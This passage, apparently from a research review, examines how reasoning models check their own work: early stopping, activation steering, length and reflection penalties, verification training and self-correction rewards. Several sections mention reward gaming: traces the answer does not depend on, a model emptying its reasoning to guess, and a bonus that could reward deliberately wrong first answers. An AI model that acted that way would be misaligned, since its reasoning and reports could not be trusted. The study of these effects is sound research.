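Counting corrective reflections also understates their effect on outcomes. If a model first answers 300, corrects it to 70 and then confirms 70 five times, one reflection in six is corrective, but that one determined the final answer. On Olympiad Bench, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 72.7% on first answers to 80.3% on final ones. If the labels are accurate, it corrected at least 28% of its wrong first answers.

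Some confirmatory checks are failures, because the reflection repeats a wrong answer it could have corrected. The remedy in those cases is a better check rather than fewer checks.

Even a check that confirms a right answer can be useful if it helps the model decide when to stop. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a recheck confirms 95% of right answers but only half of wrong ones. After one confirmation, the answer is 88% likely to be right, which may be enough to stop, or to answer instead of declining. Lee and colleagues found that models' comments on their own steps help predict whether those steps are right. Steps with favorable comments were right 78.1% of the time, and steps with unfavorable comments 45.6%. But a tenth confirmation by the same calculation adds almost nothing, and a model that keeps checking after it has enough evidence loses the benefit of knowing when to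 stop.

### What models learn from traces with more checks

Kang and colleagues also tested whether reflections are useful as training material. They took correct traces that reached the right answer more than six times and cut copies off after each of the first six candidate answers, which gave six training sets. They trained two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate each set. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the set with six answers per trace covered about half as many problems as the set with one.

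Models trained on six answers per trace scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that longer traces show a model more ways to approach the same problem. The models trained on six answers also wrote 5,636 more tokens per trace after their first answer.

Because the training traces contained mostly confirmations, the models may have had little chance to learn correction. Kang and colleagues therefore varied the share, from 0 to 100%, of training problems whose trace included a correction. Accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points, with no clear trend, and training on more corrections did not make the models better at turning a wrong candidate answer into a right one.

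### Removing checks from the trace

Removing checks and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence than counting them. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B generated them. Stopping at the first candidate saved 29.9% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that reflection had added for this model. In a less aggressive version, another small model first processed the problem and selected whether to stop at the first candidate or the third.

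Long and colleagues removed only rechecks. When the model began one, the system looked up the 30 most similar cases in a library of past rechecks. If more than 80% of those had been unnecessary, the system inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. A curt "No need to check" sometimes set off a loop of new attempts to check.

ReflCtrl changes the model's activations directly. Yan and colleagues took the difference between the average activations at the start of reflective steps and at the start of other steps. Subtracting a multiple of this difference from the activations at the start of each new step makes the model less likely to reflect.

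In the table, each row marked "mathematics" averages five tests. R1-7B and R1-8B are small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The accounting questions come from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The ReflCtrl rows use the strongest suppression that Yan and colleagues report.

| Intervention | Model and test | Tokens saved (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at first answer | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 29.9 | −3.8 |
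| Stop at first or third answer | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 24.5 | −2.9 |
| Suppress all rechecks | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 11.4 | −1.4 |
| Suppress rechecks selectively | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 8.6 | +0.5 |
| Suppress rechecks selectively | R1-7B, mathematics | 7.8 | −0.9 |
| Suppress rechecks selectively | QwQ-32B, mathematics | 8.9 | +0.6 |
| ReflCtrl | R1-8B, MATH-500 | 31.6 | −3.8 |
| ReflCtrl | QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 20.9 | −0.3 |
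| ReflCtrl | R1-8B, accounting | 30.7 | −6.4 |
| ReflCtrl | QwQ-32B, accounting | 25.3 | +0.8 |
| ReflCtrl | R1-8B, Python programming | 22.0 | +1.4 |
| ReflCtrl | QwQ-32B, Python programming | 19.6 | +0.8 |

Suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points for all three models that Long and colleagues tested, so the rechecks helped somewhat. The selective method kept most of that benefit but saved fewer tokens, at most 16.8% on any test. The 20.3% saving that the paper highlights comes from suppressing every recheck on MATH-500. The selective method's small gains in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

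Stronger models lost less accuracy when ReflCtrl suppressed their reflections. In one family of models trained in the same way, the strongest suppression lowered GSM8K accuracy by 1.6 points for the 1.5B model, 0.9 for the 7B and 0.1 for the 14B. This suggests that larger models check more than they need to, at least on problems they nearly always solve. On MATH-500, however, the 14B model lost 2.2 points.

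On MATH-500, R1-8B lost the most accuracy on problems of medium difficulty, where it fell from 60.0% to 53.2%. On problems it usually failed, accuracy stayed at about 12%. Checking seems to help most when a model can solve a problem but doesn't do so reliably.

ReflCtrl reduced other text as well as checks. For the 7B model on GSM8K, reflective text fell by 372 tokens per problem and other text by 337. The accuracy figures therefore show the combined effect of fewer checks and a generally shorter trace.

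Probes can save more tokens when the model reaches its answer early. Boppana and colleagues used them to stop reasoning early and saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on a hard science test, with similar accuracy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports a 26% saving while keeping 98% of full accuracy. Stopping every trace at the same fraction of its length lost more accuracy, especially on AIME 2025.

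Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng found that blocking reflective words raised a 7B model's score from 63.7% to 66.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, and from 38.7% to 41.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but lowered its GSM8K score from 91.2% to 89.5%. Some of the gains may come from shorter traces finishing within the experiment's limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Under that limit and without blocking, the same model scored 21.6% on AIME 2024, whereas in Kang and colleagues' experiments it scored 52.1% and took an average of 7,259 tokens to reach its first answer.

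These experiments measure the tokens saved but don't test other uses for those tokens. With a saving of 30%, ten shortened attempts use as many tokens as seven full ones. A majority vote that includes the extra attempts might make up for the lost accuracy.

### Making a model think for longer

Budget forcing, the reverse of early stopping, keeps a model reasoning by replacing its end marker with "Wait" when it tries to stop. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 with the model s1. According to *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), accuracy first rises as the reasoning gets longer, then falls as the model becomes unstable and starts repeating itself. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that overthinking begins at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

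Yan and colleagues also used ReflCtrl to increase reflection, but this was a very inefficient way to raise accuracy in the models they tested. On GSM8K and MATH-500, it increased the token count by 33% to 185% and changed accuracy by −0.3 to +0.9 points. The largest gain, for R1-8B on MATH-500, took about 2,000 extra tokens per problem.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning can lower accuracy. In one, models had to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, despite irrelevant statements about probabilities in the prompt. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it was prompted to reason longer. In a second version, with irrelevant Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on the first version and improved with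 longer reasoning on the second.

Gema and colleagues also let models choose how long to reason, and compared the shorter and longer of five responses to each question. When the questions included five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest. This comparison holds the question fixed, but confusion may have made the responses long. The tests that requested more reasoning are better evidence that length itself lowers accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1 did not show the same decline in those tests.

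Extra reasoning is also not necessarily extra checking, since the traces show that models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details. On another task, predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but irrelevant features, though a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K. Inverse scaling is therefore a risk on certain tasks, at least for these models from 2025, and not a general result of longer reasoning.

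*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that longer reasoning sharply lowered an untrained model's accuracy on questions about audio and gave no clear benefit after standard reinforcement learning. Rewarding the reasoning process reversed this.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) had five models that reason about images give an answer after every line of their traces. On questions about diagrams, 4% to 8% of traces reached the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. One model did this in 23% of its traces on mathematics problems with images. They report the same problem in text-only models on AIME 2025 and science questions.

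Asking for an answer at every line gives a model many chances to be right by luck, so these figures may overstate how often it had really solved the problem. But the rate was higher on questions with free-form answers (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where lucky guesses are more common. Stopping each trace at the first right answer would prevent all of these losses, but a system cannot do that without knowing the answer. The practical early-stopping methods that Caldarella and colleagues tested cut redundant reasoning by up to half but did not reduce the number of right answers the models lost.

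## Training on final answers: what happens to checking

Rewarding only the final answer favors checks that correct errors but does little to discourage useless ones. Whether this training makes models check more often, and whether it makes their checks more accurate, are empirical questions.

### Reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known evidence comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with GRPO, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The reward gave equal weight to getting the answer right and to putting the reasoning and answer inside the required markers. During training, the accuracy of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, and its responses grew steadily longer. In one trace, it stopped partway through an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an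 aha moment I can flag here", and went back over its steps.

To measure the change, three experts chose ten reflective words, including "wait", "check", "mistake" and "however". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek suggests that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages.

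These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because longer responses contain more of every word, and the list even includes "but". When Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH problems to both models, correct responses averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. The two studies used different problems, but by these figures reflective words did not become a larger share of the text. Another possible cause of the spike in "wait" is that DeepSeek doubled the response limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

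R1-Zero is a cleaner test than the better-known DeepSeek-R1. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, so R1 may have learned some of its checking by imitating them.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues tested whether the behavior was new. They gave the 500 problems to base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families. To detect reflection, they used both a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini, because each method alone gave false alarms. They left "wait" out of their keywords for the same reason. Nearly all the base models reflected on some problems, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, which wrote in one response that it was overthinking and should try again. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a behavior the model already had.

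They also tested whether R1-Zero's responses were more accurate when it reflected. They picked questions on which it reflected in at least one of eight responses, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate.

This result is limited evidence against reflection, since it implies that reflective responses were more accurate on slightly over half of the questions. Any question that the model always solves counts against reflection, because reflective responses cannot be more accurate than the others. A model may also reflect mostly when its reasoning has already gone wrong, which would make reflective responses look worse even if the checks helped. The comparison does show that a reflective phrase is a poor sign that an answer is right. Liu and colleagues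 add that reflection might help during training, by leading the model to try more approaches, even if it does little afterwards.

### Habits that a model brings to training

If reinforcement learning mainly amplifies existing behavior, a model that rarely checks its work should gain less from it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

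Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models with 3 billion parameters, started with similarly low scores and received exactly the same training. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already verified results and backtracked much more often than Llama. The labelling prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) distinguishes these two behaviors. Verification compares a result with a known condition, while backtracking begins only when the model abandons its approach.

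Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama the missing habits. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviors, trained Llama briefly on these, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. Three comparisons help explain why:

- Training on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text as long as the real examples, left Llama at about 30% to 35%. Longer responses alone were therefore not enough.
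- Examples that ended in wrong answers worked as well as examples that ended in right ones, so Llama was not simply learning correct solutions.
- When the examples included four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened the other two, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

The last result is good evidence that an outcome reward can increase checking where checking helps. Countdown is a favorable case, though, because checking a proposed solution only requires comparing one number with the target, while finding a solution requires a search. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of verification, since every set of examples that displayed these behaviors included backtracking.

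Mathematical knowledge could also explain the gap between model families. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.2-3B's average score on five mathematics tests from 3.3% to 6.8%. When the model had first trained on more mathematical text, its score rose from 6.0% to 14.8%. Gandhi and colleagues controlled for this by preparing two equally sized sets of mathematical documents, one rich in the four behaviors and one with few of them. Only the first set brought Llama up to Qwen's level. This shows that the behaviors mattered beyond exposure to mathematics, at least on Countdown.

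Late in training, Qwen stopped writing out its checks. Early on, it would write that 8 × 35 is 280 and that this is too high. Later, it tried combinations until it found the right one. A word count would record this as less checking, although the model was still testing each result against the target.

### Whether the checks become more accurate

To measure how accurate a check is, we need to know whether the step it examined was right. That is hard in ordinary text but easy in multiplication and Sudoku. Yu and colleagues trained transformers with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters on these two tasks. The models first learned by imitation to propose steps and mark each one right or wrong. They were then trained with GRPO, which rewarded only correct final answers.

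After training on final answers, most models were better at problems like those they had trained on, but their checking mostly did not become more accurate. They rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones. A model that accepted every step would never reject a correct one, but its checks would be useless. Both error rates fell only on the easiest problems, or where a model already rejected few correct steps.

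Much of the gain came from proposing better steps. On multiplications of six to eight digits, one version of the 4-million-parameter model proposed a correct step 68.4% of the time before reinforcement learning and 79.1% afterwards. Another version improved from 77.6% to 89.9%. Better steps also reduce the harm from lenient checking, because there are fewer wrong steps to let through. The improvement did not extend to multiplications of nine or ten digits, which were beyond the range used in training. On these, the accuracy of the 16-million-parameter model changed by at most 1.2 points in any version.

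Yu and colleagues attribute the shift towards leniency partly to the limited number of attempts in training, which makes false rejections worse than false acceptances. Leniency is also easy to learn, since changing a few parameters in the last layer can make the model mark more steps as right, whereas telling right steps from wrong ones requires a better understanding of the problem.

In another version, where the models could choose whether to check a step, training also changed how often they checked. When training sampled steps with more randomness, the two larger models learned to check much more often, especially on hard problems. With less randomness, the 4-million-parameter model still checked rarely. The smallest model checked only slightly more often in either task, probably because it seldom found a better step after rejecting one. These results suggest that outcome rewards encourage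 checking when a retry has a realistic chance of succeeding.

A further experiment varied the quality of the check. Whenever the 4-million-parameter model chose to check a step, a program replaced its verdict with one that had fixed error rates. The program accepted 10% of wrong steps throughout. The model learned to check 59.8% of steps when the program rejected 10% of right steps, but stopped checking altogether when the program rejected 40% of them.

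By Theorem 1, both checkers would raise accuracy if retries were unlimited, but training limited them, so the model abandoned the second checker. A model trained with an outcome reward can therefore learn when a check is worth the tokens it uses, even if it does not learn to check more accurately. What it learns also depends on the token limit in training, and a model that learned to skip checks under a tight limit may keep skipping them under a looser one.

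These models are tiny, use no natural language and can only accept or reject a step. A large model can improve its checks in other ways, such as choosing a different method for the second calculation, so it may not show the same shift towards leniency. When the training algorithm was PPO instead of GRPO, accuracy with checks often fell.

### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

A check can also leave the result unchanged because the model's answer is already fixed. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied whether answers depend on the written reasoning and how RLVR changes that dependence.

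Their first measure is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut the trace after each of its $T$ tokens, make the model answer, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives its eventual answer after seeing the first $k$ tokens. Then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions (here, between giving that answer and not giving it). It is zero when the two are the same. If a model is as sure of 70 on first reading the crepe-paper problem as it is after its reasoning, CIR is close to zero.

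Their second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace makes sense by itself. A program deletes the final answer from the trace. GPT-4o-mini then answers twice, once with the question and the trace and once with only the trace. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The trace "Add the length and the width of the room, 20 and 15, and double the result" would pass, but "Apply the right formula to the measurements" would probably fail.

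They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, many of them logic puzzles and manipulations of lists or grids. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1. These results show that accuracy can rise without the model coming to rely on what it writes, but not that outcome rewards generally make reasoning irrelevant, since neither measure fell on a majority of tasks. On one task, which required a series of operations on a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans.

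However, both measures reliably increased on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the model could learn many of the other tasks without reasoning. They tested this by training a second set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, these models scored about 5 points higher on average than the ones that reasoned. Where either measure had ended high, the models that reasoned scored 18 points higher.

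This plausibly explains the exception. When a model can learn a task by answering directly, the reward puts no pressure on its reasoning. Very large gains probably occur on tasks where the model needs the intermediate steps, so training reinforces traces that contain them. Across all 40 tasks, larger accuracy gains went with larger SR gains but did not significantly predict changes in CIR.

The study measures how much the answer relies on the reasoning, not whether the model checks its work. A trace with no checks can have a high CIR, and adding a useful check can lower it. Suppose the divergence averages 0.2 over a 200-token solution, and the model then adds a 200-token recheck that confirms the answer. The divergence is near zero throughout the recheck, so CIR falls to about 0.1, although the answer depends on the solution as much as before. This effect probably doesn't explain most of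 the declines, since traces that grew longer in training tended to gain in CIR and SR. But a low CIR alone isn't enough to tell a trace written for show from real reasoning followed by a long confirmation.

As with Countdown, the starting point mattered, and tasks with higher CIR and SR before training tended to have higher values afterwards. On eight tasks where both were near zero, brief training on 64 traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini, followed by RLVR, raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both, with no loss of accuracy. The same model could therefore reach the same accuracy with or without relying on its reasoning, and rewarding only the answer gave neither an advantage.

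### Putting a price on length and reflection

Developers who want fewer useless checks can penalize them. One argument for this is that wrong answers contain more reflection. Song and Zheng (2025), in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, report that R1-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, wrote "wait" 49 times per correct response on AIME 2024 and 138 times per incorrect one. But most of this difference comes from the incorrect responses being much longer. Per 1,000 characters, "wait" appeared 2.2 times in correct responses and 2.6 times in incorrect ones.

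Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, charge for both reflective words and length. A wrong response gets 0, and a right one gets

$$1 - \alpha_1\,\sigma(z_R) - \alpha_2\,\sigma(z_L).$$

Here $z_R$ is the number of standard deviations by which the response's count of reflective words exceeds the average for correct responses to the same problem, and $z_L$ is the same measure for length. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts each to a number between 0 and 1. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ sum to 0.2. The weight on reflection is 0.05 for responses with up to 40 reflective words, 0.10 for 41 to 80, and 0.15 for more than 80, so the penalty shifts from length towards reflection as the number of reflective words increases.

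A right response of average length with average reflection earns 0.90, and one that is a standard deviation above average on both earns 0.85. Any right response earns more than 0.8, so a brief wrong response never earns more than a right one. If a model is right 60% of the time, and regular checking would move its responses from average to one standard deviation above on both measures, checking raises the expected reward only if it adds more than 3.2 percentage points of accuracy. The example check from earlier adds only 1 point at this level, so it would not be worth making.

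Song and Zheng's method, ConciseR, first trains a model for accuracy and then adds a reward for brevity, but only when all the sampled responses to a problem are right. In that case response $i$ earns

$$1 + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{|o_i|}{L_{\max}}\right),$$

where $|o_i|$ is its length and $L_{\max}$ is the token limit. If any response in the group is wrong, only correctness counts. The reward for brevity thus applies exactly where an ordinary outcome reward gives GRPO no signal about useless checks. It also avoids charging for checks on problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, where they are more likely to be needed.

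The table shows average results over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Model | Change in length (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for reflection and length | R1-1.5B | −53.1 | +5.8 |
| Charge for reflection and length | R1-7B | −35.0 | +2.7 |
| Charge for reflection and length | R1-8B | −34.0 | +2.0 |
| Charge for reflection and length | Qwen3-1.7B | −38.2 | +3.0 |
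| Charge for reflection only | R1-1.5B | −29.6 | +5.6 |
| Charge for length only | R1-1.5B | −58.1 | +1.4 |
| ConciseR, second stage | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −20 to −23 | +0.8 |

On AIME 2024, for example, R1-1.5B's average response fell from 12,256 tokens to 5,951, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 34.2%. Removing reflection may not have caused the gains in accuracy. Yu, Gao and colleagues limited responses to about 16,000 tokens in their tests, so the original model's responses, given their average length, must often have been cut off on AIME. Extra training on 40,000 problems probably helped too. On GSM8K, where the limit can hardly matter, accuracy rose by 8.9 points, but three competing methods that also used reinforcement learning on the same problems gained about 4 to 6 points.

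It is harder to tell whether useful checks survived. Yu, Gao and colleagues found that reflective words became much rarer, but they did not record how often a check had corrected an error. Penalizing reflective words hurt accuracy less than penalizing length did. This is some indirect evidence that the words did not mostly introduce valuable checks, since penalizing them should otherwise have hurt accuracy more. However, the two penalties also differed in size. The model may also have kept some checks but dropped the reflective words, as Qwen did in Countdown.

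R1-8B's average rose by 2 points, mostly because of GSM8K, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 48.5% to 44.6%. The drop is only weak evidence that lost checks hurt accuracy, because the test has just 30 problems, but a lost check would be most likely to matter on hard problems like these.

ConciseR's gain of 0.8 points came mainly from one test with 40 problems, and accuracy on the others changed by less than a point. Song and Zheng also counted words before and after the second stage. "Re-check" became less common, "python" became much more common, and most other reflective words stayed about as common as before. In some responses, the model solved the problem in prose and then wrote a program to confirm the result. So the model still did some checking, possibly in a form that takes fewer tokens, but word counts can't show whether these checks caught any errors.

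Song and Zheng first tried rewarding responses for being shorter than others to the same problem, but the model began to leave its reasoning empty and guess the answer. They attribute their later success to measuring length against the token limit instead. However, one of the two failed versions, like the successful one, applied only when every response was right. In that case GRPO gives both versions the same advantages, for the same reason that it cancels the size of a small length penalty, so something else must explain the different results. One candidate is the small constant that GRPO software often adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With $\lambda$ set at only 0.000002, that constant could greatly weaken the incentive to be brief.

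### More checks, better checks or empty ones

The case for more checking is strongest when checks are reliable and a retry can succeed within the limit, as in Countdown and the experiment with controlled error rates. A penalty on tokens or a high rate of false rejections favors less checking. It is less clear whether large models also learn to check more accurately. The next comparison, between training on answers and training on verification, addresses this more directly.

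R1-Zero's results hint that its checks changed during training. Its accuracy on the hardest level of MATH rose from about 55% to 90%. The example check would add 1.75 points at 55% but lower accuracy at 90%. If R1-Zero's checks had stayed like that, the reward should eventually have discouraged them, at least on problems of this difficulty, but the model's use of reflective words increased.

The flip rate may have fallen because the model became better at recognizing right answers, or because it became less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. The second explanation would fit the traces of later open models, whose reflections rarely changed the first answer. DeepSeek's word counts can't distinguish between the two, since a model that never changes its answer can still write "wait".

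## Training that rewards checking directly

In the training experiments so far, a check earned reward only if it led to a correct final answer. Developers can also reward the check itself by having a model judge a solution and rewarding accurate judgments. How well this works depends largely on who or what decides whether a judgment is accurate.

### Training a model to mark its own answers

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some models only to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge solutions. They started both groups from the same Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and trained them with GRPO for 1,000 steps.

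In each step of the verification training, the model writes eight answers to each of 128 problems, and a program marks them against the answer key. The program discards answers that are malformed or too long, and drops any problem that the model got wrong all eight times. From the rest, it picks 128 answers to a wide range of problems, half of them right and half wrong. The model then reads each of these answers alongside its problem and judges whether the answer is right. It gets a reward if its judgment agrees with the key, but not for solving the problem.

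The even split between right and wrong answers stops the model from earning high rewards without learning to check. If 90% of the answers were right, a model that approved everything would earn 90% of the available reward. With an even split, it earns 50%, the same as random guessing.

In the table, verdict accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on solutions written by R1-7B, a different model. The other columns are averages over six mathematics tests.

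| Model and training | Verdict accuracy (%) | Problems solved (%) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 45.6 | – | – |
| 1.5B, answers only | 46.0 | 20.2 | 1,604 |
| 1.5B, verification only | 62.3 | 21.7 | 1,227 |
| 3B, untrained | 59.8 | – | – |
| 3B, answers only | 55.2 | 28.5 | 3,273 |
| 3B, verification only | 65.7 | 29.5 | 1,936 |
| 7B, untrained | 64.5 | – | – |
| 7B, answers only | 68.8 | 38.9 | 4,458 |
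| 7B, verification only | 69.5 | 38.4 | 1,152 |

Training on answers changed verdict accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest, while training on verification raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to verify. The two smaller models' results on this test support that conclusion, but at 7B the two kinds of training raised accuracy by nearly the same amount.

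Surprisingly, models trained only to verify solved about as many problems on average as models trained to solve them, and the 7B model did so with about a quarter of the tokens. It scored higher than the 7B model trained to solve problems on MATH-500 (74.7% against 70.9%) but lower on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%).

Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model with better judgment checks when it needs to and skips useless checks. A simpler possible explanation for the accuracy is that judging an answer to a competition problem often requires solving the problem, so rewarding accurate verdicts may also reinforce correct solving.

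The token saving is harder to interpret, and the accuracy gains are uncertain, because the main comparison leaves out the untrained models. Training on answers may have made responses longer, while training on verification left them short. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) lists the untrained 7B model at 73.8% on MATH-500 and 50.6% on AMC. From those baselines, training on verification raised the MATH-500 score by about a point, and training on answers lowered it by about three. Both raised the AMC score, to 59.7% with training on verification and 65.3% with training on answers. The two papers used different sampling settings, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

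Another experiment tested correction more directly by having each model continue partial solutions to 1,545 problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes. The model trained on verification recovered much more often than the model trained on answers, which did only marginally better than the untrained model. Inserted mistakes may be easier to notice than a model's own, but the result suggests that verification training improves corrections inside the trace as well as first attempts.

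Combining the two kinds of training worked best when they alternated. Alternation raised the average share of problems solved to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes, 0.9 to 2.5 points above training on answers alone. Mixing both rewards in every step worked less well and lowered the 7B model's score to 37.2%. At 3B, verification training alone did as well as alternation.

The extra training uses more computation, and these models are small. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a related scheme in which the model is trained to judge its own attempts when its progress in solving problems stalls. The report credits this with faster convergence and better solutions.

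### Rewarding improvement between attempts

An accurate verdict is useful only if the model can act on it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rewarded models for correcting their answers. In their method, SCoRe, a model answers a problem, is told there might be an error, and answers again. A program marks both answers during training, but the marks are never included in the model's input.

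Simpler methods had taught the models to keep their first answers. One model learned by imitation from pairs of wrong and right answers, and from examples in which a right answer stayed the same. It then corrected no wrong answers and changed no right answers to wrong ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer had a similar effect. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, without learning to correct mistakes.

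SCoRe avoids this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalizes the model for changing how it writes the first, so it has to learn to improve on its usual attempts. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is

$$\alpha\,(R_2 - R_1).$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the second answer earns a reward of 3 if it fixes an error, 1 if it keeps a right answer, 0 if it stays wrong, and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

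The bonus could in principle teach a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. The total reward for both answers is $(1-\alpha)R_1 + (1+\alpha)R_2$, so when $\alpha$ is above 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than two right answers. The results below show no sign of this in mathematics, where first answers improved. The fix and flip rates are calculated from the paper's figures. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems.

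| Model and test | First answer (%) | Second answer (%) | Fix rate (%) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH, before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH, after SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval, before training | 53.7 | 56.7 | 17.1 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 31.9 | 5.7 |

On MATH, the model mainly learned not to change correct answers to wrong ones. The share of all problems on which it made this mistake fell by 14.4 points, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points. On HumanEval, first answers became slightly worse, and the whole gain came from better corrections.

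SCoRe roughly doubles the output at inference because the model answers twice. Its second answer scored 2.6 points higher on MATH than the first answer of a version trained only on single answers, which scored 61.8%. The method looks better when a system would sample many solutions anyway. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote gained 7.4 points, while 16 solutions revised once each gained 10.5. This comparison matches the number of solutions but not the number of tokens.

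Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *SVR*, trained a model to decide when to stop revising. On each turn, the model gives an answer, a verdict on it, and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The reward favors right answers, successful corrections and right answers left alone. It also includes a term

$$1 - (c - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected value of this term is highest at $c = 0.7$, so the model does best by reporting its real chance of success. An answer key supplies $y$ in training. In use, the system stops when the model calls its answer correct with enough confidence.

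With this method, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 56.3% on seven mathematics tests and used 2.99 turns per problem. It matched the accuracy of a vote over ten samples from a model trained on answers, using about half the tokens. Inference also takes less compute than fixed-length revision, but more than generating one answer. Stopping every problem after the same number of turns gave worse results, which suggests that part of the gain came from selecting which answers to revise.

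### Learning to compare programs

Singh and colleagues, who designed the tournament for choosing among solutions, also trained a model to both write and compare solutions. For each programming problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct writes four programs and makes four pairwise comparisons. Hidden tests determine which programs are right.

In a comparison, the model scores both programs, and the system converts each score to a number $v$ between 0 and 1. The target $y$ is 1 for a right program and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for each score is $1 - |v - y|$ if $v$ is within 0.2 of $y$, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average for the two programs. For example, if $v$ is 0.9 for a right program and 0.3 for a wrong one, the individual rewards are 0.9 and 0, and the total reward is 0.45.

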